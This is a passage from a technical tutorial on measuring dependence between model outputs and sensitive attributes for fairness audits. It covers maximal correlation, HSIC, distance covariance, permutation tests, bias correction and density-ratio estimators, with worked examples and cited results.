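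Sorting people into bands creates larger groups but can hide the dependence. Suppose a lender's applicants range evenly in age from 20 to 80, and the lender approves everyone under 35 or over 65 and nobody else. An auditor who splits the applicants at 50 finds an approval rate of 50% on both sides, while a split at 35 gives 100% below and 33% above. Narrow bands reduce this risk but soon contain too few people, especially in combination with other attributes. In the COMPAS training data used in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, the group of men with ethnicity "Other" contained only five people over 65.

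Maximal correlation, HSIC and distance covariance do not require dividing attributes into bands. All three use the fact that S and R are independent exactly when Cov(f(S), g(R)) = 0 for every pair of bounded functions f and g. Plain covariance checks only the pair f(S) = S and g(R) = R. Maximal correlation is the largest correlation over all pairs, while HSIC and distance covariance add up squared covariances over a large family of pairs.

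### Maximal correlation

The maximal correlation of S and R is

HGR(S, R) = max Corr(f(S), g(R)),

where f and g range over all functions that give a finite, nonzero variance. (Strictly, it is the least upper bound, since no single pair may reach it.) The initials stand for Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi. It ranges from 0 to 1, is 0 only under independence, and is 1 whenever one variable determines the other.

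Alfréd Rényi set out seven requirements for a measure of dependence in *On Measures of Dependence* (1959):

- It exists for any two variables that are not constant.
- It is symmetric.
- It lies between 0 and 1.
- It is 0 exactly when the variables are independent.
- It is 1 if either variable is a function of the other.
- One-to-one transformations of either variable leave it unchanged.
- It equals the absolute correlation if the variables are jointly Gaussian.

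Maximal correlation satisfies all seven of Rényi's postulates for a measure of dependence. Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui introduced it to fairness problems with continuous attributes in *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments* (2019).

It also gives a guarantee that covers every age band at once. Membership of a band is a function of age, and a thresholded decision is a function of the score, so the correlation between them can't exceed the maximal correlation of age and score. If the band holds a share p of applicants and the bank approves a share q overall, the formula for the correlation of two yes/no variables gives

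gap between the band and everyone else ≤ HGR × √[q(1 − q) / (p(1 − p))].

With a maximal correlation of 0.1, the gap is at most 0.125 for any band that holds 20% of applicants and at most 0.23 for any band that holds 5%. The auditor does not have to choose the bands or the threshold in advance.

If both variables have finitely many values, the calculation is easy. Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, use a result by Witsenhausen. The analyst builds a table with the entries

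Q(s, r) = P(s, r) / √(P(s)P(r))

and computes its singular values, which any linear algebra package can do. The largest is always 1 and corresponds to constant functions. The second largest is the maximal correlation.

For continuous variables there is no such table, so the analyst has to search for f and g. Grari and colleagues transform each variable with its own neural network and train the two networks to maximize the correlation between their outputs.

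A measure that transforms only one variable can miss dependence that transforming both would detect. Adversarial training usually transforms only the output, because the adversary predicts the sensitive attribute as it stands. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Rényi Minimization* (Grari, El Hajouji and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which this fails. The attribute S is normally distributed, and the output determines S² but not the sign of S. If S has a mean of zero, the best prediction of S under squared error is 0 for everyone, so the adversary finds no dependence, although the maximal correlation is 1. If the mean equals the standard deviation, the highest correlation the adversary can find is between 0.63 and 0.89. The problem does not arise when the attribute is binary, because the mean of a binary attribute determines its whole distribution.

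### How maximal correlation relates to chi-squared

The squared entries of Q add up to 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals. They also add up to the sum of the squared singular values. Removing the first singular value, which is 1, leaves

χ² = σ₂² + σ₃² + σ₄² + …

The first term on the right is the squared maximal correlation, so it never exceeds chi-squared. If either variable has only two values, it is the only term and equals chi-squared. In example A, where two groups had equal average scores but different distributions, chi-squared was 5/9, so the maximal correlation is 0.75.

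The sum also gives a lower bound on the maximal correlation. If the variable with fewer values has k of them, the sum has at most k − 1 terms, none larger than the squared maximal correlation, which is therefore at least χ²/(k − 1). For four racial groups, a chi-squared of 0.03 implies a maximal correlation between 0.10 and 0.17.

For continuous variables, chi-squared can be much larger than the squared maximal correlation. If S and R are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, the squared maximal correlation is ρ² and chi-squared is ρ²/(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.1 these are 0.0100 and 0.0101, but at ρ = 0.9 they are 0.81 and 4.26. Grari and colleagues warn that a penalty on chi-squared may therefore punish some useful models too heavily, so they also estimate maximal correlation directly. The warning mostly applies to strong dependence, because the two penalties are almost the same once training has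 made the dependence weak, at least in the Gaussian case.

### HSIC depends on its kernels

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses a kernel, a function k(r, r′) that measures how similar two values are. To estimate HSIC from n people, the analyst makes one table of similarities between the model's outputs for them and another of similarities between their attributes, then centers both tables so that every row and column averages zero. The estimate is essentially the average product of matching entries, so it is large when people with similar attributes tend to get similar outputs. The amount of computation grows with n² because the tables cover every pair of people.

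Each kernel corresponds to a family of functions, and HSIC adds up the squared covariances over that family. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−(r − r′)²/(2σ²)), and its family is rich enough that if both variables use this kernel, HSIC is zero only when they are independent. The linear kernel is the product r × r′, and its family contains only straight lines. If two numerical variables both use linear kernels, HSIC is their squared covariance.

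*FairSplit* uses this version in its theorem about demographic parity. With one indicator variable Sⱼ for each group, it becomes

HSIC = Σⱼ Cov(R, Sⱼ)².

For two groups, this is 2[p(1 − p)]² times the squared difference in average scores. Like the covariance, it is zero in example A. An HSIC of zero may therefore show no more than a covariance of zero would, so the reader has to know which kernels the analyst used.

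A linear kernel on group indicators does not limit the dependence HSIC can detect if the output has a Gaussian kernel, because every function of a group label is a weighted sum of indicators. *FairSplit* trains with this combination. It divides a network's embedding into two parts, penalizes the HSIC between one part and the sensitive attribute, and gives the classifier only that part. An HSIC of exactly zero would mean that this part is fully independent of the attribute.

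In practice, the penalty removed mainly the linear dependence. The researchers trained new models, called probes, to predict the sensitive attribute from the part that the classifier uses:

| Dataset and attribute | Chance | Linear probe | Neural network probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS, four groups by sex and age | 25% | 25.3% | 35.2% |
| UTKFace photographs, three racial groups | 33% | 48.9% | 60.6% |
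| Adult, sex | 50% | 60.5% | 78.5% |

On Adult, the neural network probe did only slightly better on an embedding trained without a fairness penalty (79.1%). A penalty lowers HSIC but not to zero, and the remaining dependence can still carry much information about a person's group.

*FairSplit* also compared its theoretical limit with the actual gap in average outputs. The limit was 2.0 times the gap on Adult and 14.3 times on COMPAS, where the smallest group is 5% of the population.

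The bandwidth σ of a Gaussian kernel sets how far apart two values can be and still count as similar. In example A, with linear kernels on the group indicators, HSIC is 0.020 at a bandwidth of 0.3, the spacing between scores. At a bandwidth of 3 it falls to 0.000004, because a kernel much wider than the data is nearly flat, so all scores count as similar. Both values are positive, as the theory requires, but sampling noise would hide the second in any realistic dataset. *FairSplit* reports that its results changed little across a range of bandwidths, but an auditor should still check whether this holds for the data at hand.

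The largest possible value of HSIC depends on the kernels, so researchers often divide HSIC by the geometric mean of each variable's HSIC with itself, which gives a value between 0 and 1.

### Distance covariance

Distance covariance needs no kernel or bandwidth. Huang and Liu (2024), in *Bridging Fairness Gaps*, define it through characteristic functions, which are averages of waves such as e^(itR). For two numerical variables R and S, it adds up the squared size of the covariance between the waves e^(itR) and e^(isS) over all frequencies t and s, with weights of 1/(π²t²s²). Doubling either frequency quarters the weight, so slow trends across the range of ages count for much more than rapid alternations. Every frequency has a positive weight, so the total is zero only if R and S are independent.

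The sample version is much simpler. The analyst computes the distance between each pair of people's scores and between their attributes, centers both tables as for HSIC, and averages the products of matching entries. The result has no upper limit and depends on the units. To get distance correlation, which lies between 0 and 1, the analyst divides this result by the geometric mean of the same quantity computed for each variable with itself, then takes the square root.

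In example B, the lender gives a score of 1 to the young and the old, coded −1 and 1, and a score of 0 to the middle band, coded 0. The centered distances are:

| Two people | Share of pairs | Distance in age code | Distance in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both young or both old | 2/9 | −10/9 | −2/9 |
| Both middle | 1/9 | −4/9 | −8/9 |
| One middle, one not | 4/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| One young, one old | 2/9 | 8/9 | −2/9 |

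Multiplying the last two columns and averaging over all pairs gives 8/81. The same calculation gives 40/81 for the age code with itself and 16/81 for the score with itself. The squared distance correlation is therefore 8/√(40 × 16), or 0.316, and the distance correlation is 0.56.

Distance correlation is still 0.56 when the codes are typical ages of 25, 45 and 75. Replacing the single code with one indicator per age band raises it to 0.84, although both codings carry the same information. Distance correlation therefore fails Rényi's requirement that one-to-one transformations leave the measure unchanged. It can also be below 1 when one variable completely determines the other, so a value of 0.56 does not mean that the dependence is moderate.

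The measures compare as follows on example B, with the single age code:

| Measure | Zero only under independence | Range | Main cost for n people | Example B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation | No | −1 to 1 | One average | 0 |
| HSIC, linear kernels | No | 0 upward | One average | 0 |
| HSIC, Gaussian kernels | Yes | Depends on kernels | n² similarities | 0.014 at σ = 1 |
| Distance correlation | Yes | 0 to 1 | n² distances | 0.56 |
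| Maximal correlation | Yes | 0 to 1 | Small table, or a search over functions | 1 |
| Chi-squared, joint versus product | Yes | 0 upward | Small table, or a density estimate | 1 |

For equalized odds, Huang and Liu use conditional distance covariance, which is zero exactly when the output and the attribute are independent given the true label.

### Objections to maximal correlation

Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023), in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML*, argue that maximal correlation has shortcomings in meaning, interpretability and robustness.

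One difficulty with maximal correlation is that an erratic function can produce the maximum. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose age is an odd number and refuses everyone else. Age determines the decision, so the maximal correlation is 1. If ages are uniform from 20 to 79, the distance correlation is only about 0.04, because the decision alternates with each year of age. The lender is deciding by age, so a guarantee that covers every possible set of ages has to cover this rule, even though few people would call it discrimination against the young or the old. Whether that coverage is worthwhile depends on whether anyone could plausibly use such a rule.

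Erratic functions cause more trouble in samples. If every applicant has a different income, some function of income matches the scores perfectly, so the unrestricted maximal correlation of the sample is 1 even if income and score are independent. Any useful estimate has to restrict the functions, and Huang and Liu object that the result depends heavily on this restriction and may be far from the true value. Grari and colleagues prove that their neural estimate converges to the true maximal correlation as the sample grows, for a suitable choice of networks. This only partly answers the objection, because it doesn't establish which networks are suitable for 5,000 applicants or whether training will find the best functions.

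Like an f-divergence, maximal correlation does not measure the size of an effect. If a score equals 0.5 plus one ten-thousandth of the applicant's age, applicants aged 20 to 80 score between 0.502 and 0.508, yet the maximal correlation is 1. This dependence matters to a bank, because a threshold of 0.505 would approve everyone over 50 and refuse everyone younger. It hardly matters to an insurer whose output is a price, because prices would differ by only about 1%.

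Plotting the functions that the search found makes maximal correlation easier to interpret. In an artificial dataset, Grari and colleagues made one feature depend on the sine of the sensitive attribute among people with a positive label. The network that transformed the attribute learned a function that closely matched a sine curve, which showed the form of the bias. Training with the penalty reduced the estimated maximal correlation between prediction and attribute from 0.30 to 0.04, while accuracy fell from 79% to 68%. Plots of these functions are easy to read for a single attribute such as age, but much harder to read when the function takes several attributes.

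### Choosing which dependence to forbid

Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi propose an indicator that lets the user choose the functions. The user picks a short list, such as the first k powers of age, and fits the output by least squares:

R ≈ a₀ + a₁S + a₂S² + … + aₖSᵏ.

The generalized disparate impact is |a₁| + … + |aₖ|. With k = 1, it is |Cov(S, R)| / Var(S), the change in output per unit of the attribute. For two groups coded 0 and 1, this is the difference in their average outputs, which is the parity gap when the output is a yes/no decision. Unlike maximal correlation, it shrinks when the effect shrinks, and the analyst can see which term is responsible.

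In example B, the value is 0 for k = 1 and 1 for k = 2, because the score is exactly S². The user can also constrain the coefficients separately. For instance, an insurer might allow premiums to rise steadily with age up to some limit but forbid any curvature. A single measure of overall dependence can't express such a rule.

This flexibility means that the indicator can miss whatever the list leaves out. It also covers only average outputs, so it is zero in example A for any list of functions. Its size depends on the units too. With typical ages of 25, 45 and 75 in place of the codes −1, 0 and 1, the value for k = 2 in example B falls from 1 to 0.17, although the decisions are the same. The indicator is better suited to an organization that knows which relationships it wants to limit than to an auditor looking for unknown ones.

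### Several attributes at once

In example C, approval was independent of sex and of race but depended on their combination, so the separate distance covariances for each attribute add up to zero. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* compares two versions of distance covariance that include the combination and accept any mix of yes/no, categorical and continuous attributes.

The paper introduces concatenated distance covariance, which is the ordinary distance covariance between the model's output and a single list of all of a person's attributes. It is zero exactly when the output is independent of the attributes jointly.

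The concatenated measure works in example C because of how it measures the distance between people. If sex and race are coded as 0 or 1, two people who differ in one attribute are 1 apart, and two who differ in both are √2, or 1.41, apart. If the distance for two differences were 2, the concatenated measure would equal the sum of the separate measures, which is zero. Because the distance is smaller, the squared distance covariance is 0.012 and the distance correlation is 0.21. The paper proves that, in general, the concatenated measure is the sum of the separate distance covariances plus a term for the attributes' joint effect.

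The scale of each attribute also matters because the measure depends on distances. If the attributes are age in years and sex coded as 0 or 1, two people ten years apart have a distance of 10 if they are the same sex and 10.05 if they are not. Sex then hardly affects the measure, so the analyst should first put the attributes on comparable scales.

Joint distance covariance, an earlier measure by Chakraborty and Zhang, tests whether the output and all the attributes are mutually independent. It also detects the pattern in example C, but includes the attributes' dependence on each other. If age and ethnicity are associated, as they are in COMPAS, no change to the model can bring the measure to zero. A strong penalty then keeps acting on terms that the model can't remove. This problem doesn't arise in example C, where sex and race are independent.

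The researchers tested both as penalties on two datasets. For COMPAS, the sensitive attributes were sex, ethnicity (four categories) and age in years. The second dataset held 100,000 French-style motor insurance policies from 2009 and 2010, and the model predicted how often a customer would claim for damage to others' property. Its sensitive attributes were sex and region (ten categories), which were nearly independent of each other. The insurance model used neither as an input, since EU law forbids pricing by sex.

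| Data and penalty | Share of prediction variance between subgroups | Prediction quality on test data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS, none | 0.250 | 66.3% accuracy |
| COMPAS, concatenated | 0.091 | 63.2% accuracy |
| COMPAS, joint | 0.105 | 64.6% accuracy |
| Insurance, none | 0.081 | 0.545 deviance (lower is better) |
| Insurance, concatenated | 0.006 | 0.549 deviance |
| Insurance, joint | 0.006 | 0.554 deviance |

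The variance share covers only average predictions, so the researchers also measured how far, on average, each subgroup's whole distribution was from the pooled one. They call this average the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and it equals the mutual information between prediction and subgroup. It fell from 0.19 to about 0.03 on COMPAS with either penalty, and from 0.028 to below 0.002 on the insurance data. Tests still rejected independence for the COMPAS models. The researchers expected this because they had chosen moderate penalties.

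At a similar level of dependence, the joint penalty gave more accurate predictions on COMPAS, and the concatenated penalty did so on the insurance data. The joint penalty showed the predicted instability on COMPAS, but only slightly. As the penalty weight rose from 40 to 80, mutual information on validation data rose from 0.0191 to 0.0196 under the joint penalty but kept falling under the concatenated one, from 0.0237 to 0.0212. A better argument than stability for the concatenated penalty is that it can reach zero and that zero has a clear meaning.

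Both versions need a number of steps proportional to n², compared with n³ for an earlier kernel method that also handles mixed attributes.

### Rankings and monotone dependence

Some systems produce a ranking instead of a score or a decision. *Fair Bubble Sort* (Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues, 2026) uses Kendall's correlation to define fairness for rankings with a continuous attribute. The correlation is the number of pairs in which the person with the higher attribute value ranks lower, minus the number in which that person ranks higher, divided by the total number of pairs. By this criterion, a ranking is perfectly fair when the correlation is zero. With two groups, this means that a random member of one group is equally likely to rank above or below a random member of the other.

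They chose Kendall's correlation because it allows an efficient algorithm. Swapping two neighbors in the ranking changes the order of only that pair, so each swap has a known effect on fairness. Their algorithm swaps neighbors until it meets the fairness target, and they prove that no ranking meets it by reordering fewer pairs. A swap's effect on distance correlation or HSIC depends on the whole ranking, which rules out this kind of proof.

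However, the criterion detects only monotone dependence, a tendency for rank to rise or fall with the attribute. A ranking that puts the young and the old at the top in random order and everyone in the middle band at the bottom, as in example B, is perfectly fair by this criterion.

Ferrara and colleagues used measures other than Kendall's correlation to check how much dependence their method leaves. Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks. The last column gives the largest difference, in standard deviations, in the attribute's distribution between the top, middle and bottom thirds of the ranking. Each cell shows the value before and after the algorithm brought Kendall's correlation to zero, or as near as the number of pairs allows.

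| Dataset: ranked by, attribute | Spearman | Distance correlation | HSIC, normalized | Difference between thirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communities: violent crime, poverty | 0.62 → 0.19 | 0.57 → 0.36 | 0.300 → 0.143 | 1.26 → 0.40 |
| COMPAS: risk score, age | 0.42 → 0.13 | 0.41 → 0.23 | 0.131 → 0.042 | 0.94 → 0.48 |
| Law School: admission test, college grades | 0.22 → 0.06 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.032 → 0.003 | 0.47 → 0.15 |
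| German credit: loan size, age | 0.03 → 0.01 | 0.06 → 0.07 | 0.005 → 0.005 | 0.16 → 0.17 |

On the first three datasets, every measure fell substantially, so the simple criterion removed a good deal of dependence it does not directly target. But on the communities data, a ranking with a perfect fairness rating still had a distance correlation of 0.36 with poverty. Ferrara and colleagues attribute the remainder to non-monotone dependence, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Spearman's correlation, which measures monotone dependence, was still 0.19. The German credit values mean little, since a sample of 1,000 people can easily produce a distance correlation of 0.07 by chance.

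### Matching the measure to the data

The table lists a reasonable first choice for each combination of output and attribute.

| Output | Sensitive attribute | Measure | Main caution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no decision | Two groups | Parity gap, or covariance divided by p(1 − p) | Holds only at the current threshold |
| Yes/no decision | Several groups, or combinations of groups | Approval rate of each group, or chi-squared | Small groups have little weight in chi-squared |
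| Score | Groups | Total variation or another f-divergence between score distributions | Can be too strict if the bank only applies thresholds |
| Decision or score | Age or income, to detect unknown dependence | Distance correlation, or HSIC with Gaussian kernels | A value below 1 can hide complete dependence |
| Decision or score | Age or income, to limit the gap for every band | Maximal correlation | The estimate depends on the functions searched |
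| Score or price | Age or income, where some trend is acceptable | Generalized disparate impact | Covers only average outputs and the chosen functions |
| Any | Several attributes of different types | Concatenated distance covariance | Attributes need comparable scales |
| Ranking | Age or income | Kendall's correlation, with distance correlation as a check | Kendall's correlation misses U-shaped patterns |

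## Estimating dependence from a sample

A divergence's guarantees apply to the true distributions, but an auditor has only a sample. A covariance or a parity gap depends only on averages, which can be estimated fairly well from a few hundred people per group. Estimating a divergence requires the share of each group at every score, and some of those shares may be based on two or three people. *Decoding collective communications using information theory tools*, a paper on the movement of animal groups, describes the same contrast when continuous data are sorted into bins, which barely changes a mean but directly affects entropy, the quantity used to calculate mutual information.

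### The steps of an audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lender's scores depend on sex.

1. Choose the output: the decision if the lender will keep one threshold, and otherwise the score.
2. Count the people with each combination of output and group, using people whose data played no part in training. Continuous scores have to go into bins, and the auditor should fix the bins without looking at the groups.
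3. Compute the measure from the table.
4. Compare the result with what chance alone would produce.
5. Attach an interval that shows how large the true value could be.
6. Report the size of every group and the number of bins along with the result.

### Dependence that arises by chance

The obvious way to compute a divergence is to put the sample's shares into the formula, which gives a "plug-in" estimate. This estimate is too high on average. Even if score and group are independent, the groups' shares in a sample almost never match exactly. A divergence counts every mismatch as positive, so the mismatches add up instead of canceling. For a table with r outputs and s groups, independent data give an average chi-squared of about

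(r − 1)(s − 1) / n.

With 1,000 people, two groups and 20 score bins, the chi-squared divergence estimated from a sample averages about 19/1,000, or 0.019, even when the score is independent of the group. For two groups, this divergence is the squared maximal correlation, so a perfectly fair score would appear to have a maximal correlation of about √0.019, or 0.14, with the group. The ordinary correlation in the same data averages zero and has a standard deviation of only 0.03.

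The table shows the average chi-squared for independent data with two groups, with the apparent correlation in brackets.

| People | 2 bins | 20 bins | 100 bins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.001 (0.03) | 0.019 (0.14) | 0.099 (0.31) |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 (0.01) | 0.0019 (0.04) | 0.0099 (0.10) |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 (0.003) | 0.00019 (0.01) | 0.00099 (0.03) |

Other divergences have the same problem. With 500 people in each group and 20 equally filled bins, total variation averages about 0.11 under independence. For mutual information, *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) derives an upward bias of about (r − 1)(s − 1)/(2n) nats. In one example, a motor insurance portfolio with three age classes (r = 3) and four classes of claim severity (s = 4), the true mutual information is 0.0097 nats. With 100 drivers (n = 100), the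 bias is 0.03 nats, about three times as large.

The simplest correction is to subtract the expected bias. Bâ recommends this for samples of up to 200 people and considers it optional from 500. That advice suits a table of 12 cells but not larger ones. With 500 people, two groups and 20 bins, the bias is 0.019 nats, far more than the 0.001 nats at which there can already be a sizable parity gap.

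A similar correction exists for Cramér's V, which rescales chi-squared to lie between 0 and 1 and takes the square root. Bergsma's *A bias-correction for Cramér’s and Tschuprow’s* reports simulations in which the corrected version did better than the usual one on tables larger than two by two, and its advantage grew with larger tables and smaller samples. But subtraction corrects only the average. In the example with 1,000 people, the chi-squared of independent data still has a standard deviation of about 0.006.

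### Permutation tests

A permutation test shows what values the measure would take by chance. The auditor shuffles the group labels among the people in the sample, leaving their scores unchanged, and recomputes the measure. Shuffling breaks any link between score and group but preserves the distribution of scores and the group sizes. The auditor repeats this, say, 999 times. The result is significant at the 5% level if fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original.

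In the example with 20 bins, the shuffled values average 0.019, and 5% of them exceed about 0.030, so a chi-squared of 0.019 is typical when there is no dependence. The upward bias does not invalidate the test because it affects the real and shuffled values equally. The same test works for HSIC, distance correlation or a trained critic, provided the auditor repeats the whole procedure, including any training, after each shuffle.

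The permutation test is exact for the hypothesis of independence, but DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* that it can go wrong when used to test a narrower claim. Suppose 900 majority applicants have scores with a standard deviation of 0.1, 100 minority applicants have scores with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the true averages are equal. A permutation test on the difference in averages, at the 5% level, then rejects about 36% of the time. Rejecting independence is correct because the spread of scores differs between the groups, but it would be wrong to conclude that one group has a higher average.

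DiCiccio and colleagues recommend dividing the difference by its estimated standard error, both in the real data and after each shuffle. In large samples, this makes the test also valid for checking whether the groups' averages are equal. The problem doesn't arise for approval rates, because two groups with the same approval rate have the same distribution of decisions. For equalized odds with a yes/no label, the auditor shuffles group labels only among people with the same true label.

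A statistically significant dependence can be too small to matter. Among a million applicants in two equal groups, a parity gap of 0.003 is clearly significant but hardly matters in practice. *StereoTales* (2026), a study of stereotypes in language models, therefore requires an association to pass a randomized exact test and to have a bias-corrected Cramér's V above a threshold, which is 0.3 when one variable has only two values. That threshold would be far too high for lending, since with equal groups and an overall approval rate of 50%, a V of 0.3 corresponds to a parity gap of 0.3.

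### Intervals that miss the truth

Bootstrapping is a common way to get an interval. The analyst draws new samples from the data with replacement, computes the measure for each one and takes the middle 95% of the results. This can fail for a divergence, because resampling treats the chance mismatches in the data as real and adds new ones. Suppose the sensitive attribute and the prediction are independent but the sample chi-squared is 0.019, as in the example. The resampled values then average about 0.038, and the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.06, which excludes the true value of zero.

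Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same bias in summaries of differences across many groups, including the largest difference between any two groups, the average distance from the mean and the variance of the groups' rates. For the variance, the bias equals the average sampling variance of the groups' rates. If 5,000 people fall into 100 groups of 50, and the true rate is 0.8 in every group, the bias is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032. The observed rates would then have a standard deviation of about 0.057, even though the true rates are all the same.

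Subtracting the sampling variance once corrects the estimate but not its bootstrap interval, because resampling adds a second round of noise. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the variance from both rounds. In 1,000 simulations with 100 groups of equal size whose true rates differed, nominal 95% intervals contained the true variance 15% of the time without correction, 68% with the single correction and 95% with the double correction.

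They also trained a classifier on the Adult data and compared true positive rates across races and across age groups. The uncorrected intervals for the variance between groups excluded zero, while the double-corrected ones included it. The test set was too small to show whether the rates differed. Some combinations of race and gender had fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band had only one.

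A fair model can also be hard to certify. If the 20-bin table gives a chi-squared of 0.019, true values up to about 0.014 are compatible with the data at the 95% level. For equal groups, the chi-squared bound at 0.014 allows a parity gap of up to 0.12. Larger samples help a great deal. *Generalized Cramér's coefficient via f-divergence for contingency tables* (2022) reports that confidence intervals for divergence-based measures performed well for both weak and strong associations in tables with 16 cells and 5,000 people.

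### Choosing bins or a bandwidth

Fewer bins reduce the bias but can hide real dependence. In the earlier example of two groups whose scores alternate in steps of 0.01, the total variation between the groups is 1 with bins of width 0.01, 0.2 with bins of width 0.05, and 0 with bins of width 0.1. Binning processes the score, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot increase the true divergence. A limit based on binned scores covers only decisions that treat everyone in a bin alike, such as thresholds at bin edges.

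No simple rule gives the best bin size. Ross (2014) found in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets* that estimates of mutual information were too high when bins held few points and too low when they held many. The best size also depends on the shape of the score distribution, which an auditor does not know in advance. In two artificial datasets with 10,000 points and the same group frequencies, it was about 100 points per bin when the scores followed a square wave and about 600 when they followed normal distributions. For roughly normal data, Ince, Giordano and colleagues (2016), in *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information*, prefer equally filled bins to bins of equal width, because equal widths leave few observations in the outer bins.

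Ross avoids bins by using nearest neighbors. For each person, the method finds the distance to the k-th closest score in the same group, then counts how many people from all groups lie within that distance. If the groups have separate ranges of scores, nearly all of those people belong to the person's own group. If score and group are independent, each group appears among the people counted in proportion to its size. Averaging a function of these counts over everyone gives the mutual information. The method worked well whenever k was small, and no single bin size did better on both kinds of data. It is less suitable for scores with many ties, such as credit scores rounded to the nearest ten, because the distance to the k-th neighbor is then often zero.

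Kernel density estimation replaces each person's score with a smooth bump and adds up the bumps to get a curve for each group. A narrow bandwidth makes the curves fit individual scores too closely and overstates dependence, while a wide one smooths away real differences between groups. If two groups' scores are normal with slightly different averages, a bandwidth equal to the scores' standard deviation roughly halves chi-squared.

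### Density ratios

An f-divergence depends on the two distributions only through their ratio, so an analyst can estimate the ratio without estimating either distribution separately. One way is to train a classifier to predict the group from the score. By Bayes' rule,

P(r | S = 1) / P(r | S = 0) = [P(S = 1 | r) / P(S = 0 | r)] × [(1 − p) / p],

where p is the share of people in group 1. The classifier supplies the probabilities on the right.

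Fukuchi and Sakuma fit the ratio directly. They prove that, with high probability, the true divergence is at most the estimate plus a term measuring how badly the fitted ratio matches the data, plus an error proportional to 1/√n. A guarantee requires an upper bound like this, but the proof assumes that the true ratio stays between fixed limits and that the functions used to check the match are rich enough. The first assumption fails in example A, where some scores occur in only one group.

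### Why a weak critic finds too little

A critic is a function T, often a neural network, that an analyst trains to tell two distributions apart. For chi-squared, training maximizes

E_P[T] − E_Q[T] − ¼ E_Q[T²],

where E_P and E_Q are averages under the two distributions. Writing h for the ratio P/Q minus 1, and completing the square, shows that this equals

χ²(P ‖ Q) − E_Q[(h − T/2)²].

The last term is never negative, so every critic gives a lower bound on the true divergence. The shortfall is the average squared error of T/2 as an estimate of h. A critic that cannot represent h gives too small a value, however much data there is.

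Now restrict the critic to straight lines. The best intercept centers the critic on Q's average, so T(r) = a(r − μ_Q) for some slope a. With Δ for the difference in means, μ_P − μ_Q, the expression becomes

aΔ − ¼ a² Var_Q(R).

It is largest at a = 2Δ / Var_Q(R), where it equals

Δ² / Var_Q(R).

With a linear critic, the chi-squared estimate is the squared difference in means divided by the variance. The difference in two groups' average scores is the covariance divided by p(1 − p), where p is one group's share of the sample, so the analyst is measuring covariance again. If the analyst instead compares each group with the pooled scores and averages the results, weighted by group size, the estimate is exactly the squared correlation between score and group.

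In example A, the true joint-to-product chi-squared is 5/9. A linear critic gives 0 because the means are equal. A critic of the form ar² + c gives 0.014, and one that combines r and r² gives the full 5/9, because a quadratic can pass through any values at the three possible scores.

Choosing a different f-divergence doesn't help. For a general f, the critic's lower bound is E_P[T] − E_Q[f\*(T)], where f\*(u) is the maximum of ut − f(t) over t. Setting t = 1 shows that f\*(u) is at least u, so the bound is at most E_P[T] − E_Q[T]. With a linear critic and equal means, that difference is zero, so the bound cannot be positive.

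These lower bounds hold for the true distributions. A flexible critic can fit chance patterns among the people used to train it and give too high a value on them. For example, a critic with one free value per bin reproduces the plug-in chi-squared, including its bias. The auditor should therefore evaluate the critic on other people, where its value is on average no higher than the true divergence. A clearly positive result is then evidence of dependence, but a result near zero is not evidence of independence. The auditor also cannot use a critic's value in the formulas that limit the parity gap, because they require an upper bound on the divergence.

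Ince and colleagues accept the same limitation to get a faster, less noisy estimate. For continuous variables, they convert the values to ranks, map the ranks onto a normal distribution and compute the mutual information as if the transformed variables were jointly Gaussian. This also gives a lower bound, and it depends only on the correlation of the transformed variables, so it would miss a U-shaped pattern.

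| Estimator | Main choice | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binning | Number of bins | Too high with few people per bin, too low with wide bins |
| Kernel density | Bandwidth | Too high if narrow, too low if wide |
| Nearest neighbors | Number of neighbors k | Noisy if k is small, too coarse if k is large |
| Density ratio from a classifier | Type of classifier | A few extreme ratios can dominate |
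| Critic, evaluated on new people | Type of critic | Too low on average unless the critic is ideal |

### When the estimator changes the ranking

These choices can change which of two models looks fairer. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement in Regression*, trained 22 models, from traditional algorithms to neural networks, on each of three tasks: predicting students' grades in the Law School data (about 20,000 records), crime in US communities (about 2,000) and individuals' medical charges (about 1,300). They measured each model's dependence on the sensitive attribute with several density-ratio estimators and compared the resulting rankings.

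For independence of prediction and attribute, the table gives the Kendall correlation between the ranking of models from plain logistic regression and the ranking from each other estimator. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means the rankings agree on the order of half of all pairs of models. Ridge and lasso are logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, the kernel versions can fit curved relationships, and the least-squares methods fit the ratio directly.

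| Estimator | Law School | Communities | Medical charges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ridge | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lasso | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian kernel | 0.73 | 0.06 | −0.39 |
| Polynomial kernel | 0.11 | −0.29 | 0.07 |
| Least squares (LSIF) | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Least squares (uLSIF, α = 0.25) | 0.60 | 0.13 | −0.12 |
| Least squares (uLSIF, α = 1) | −0.34 | 0.27 | −0.01 |

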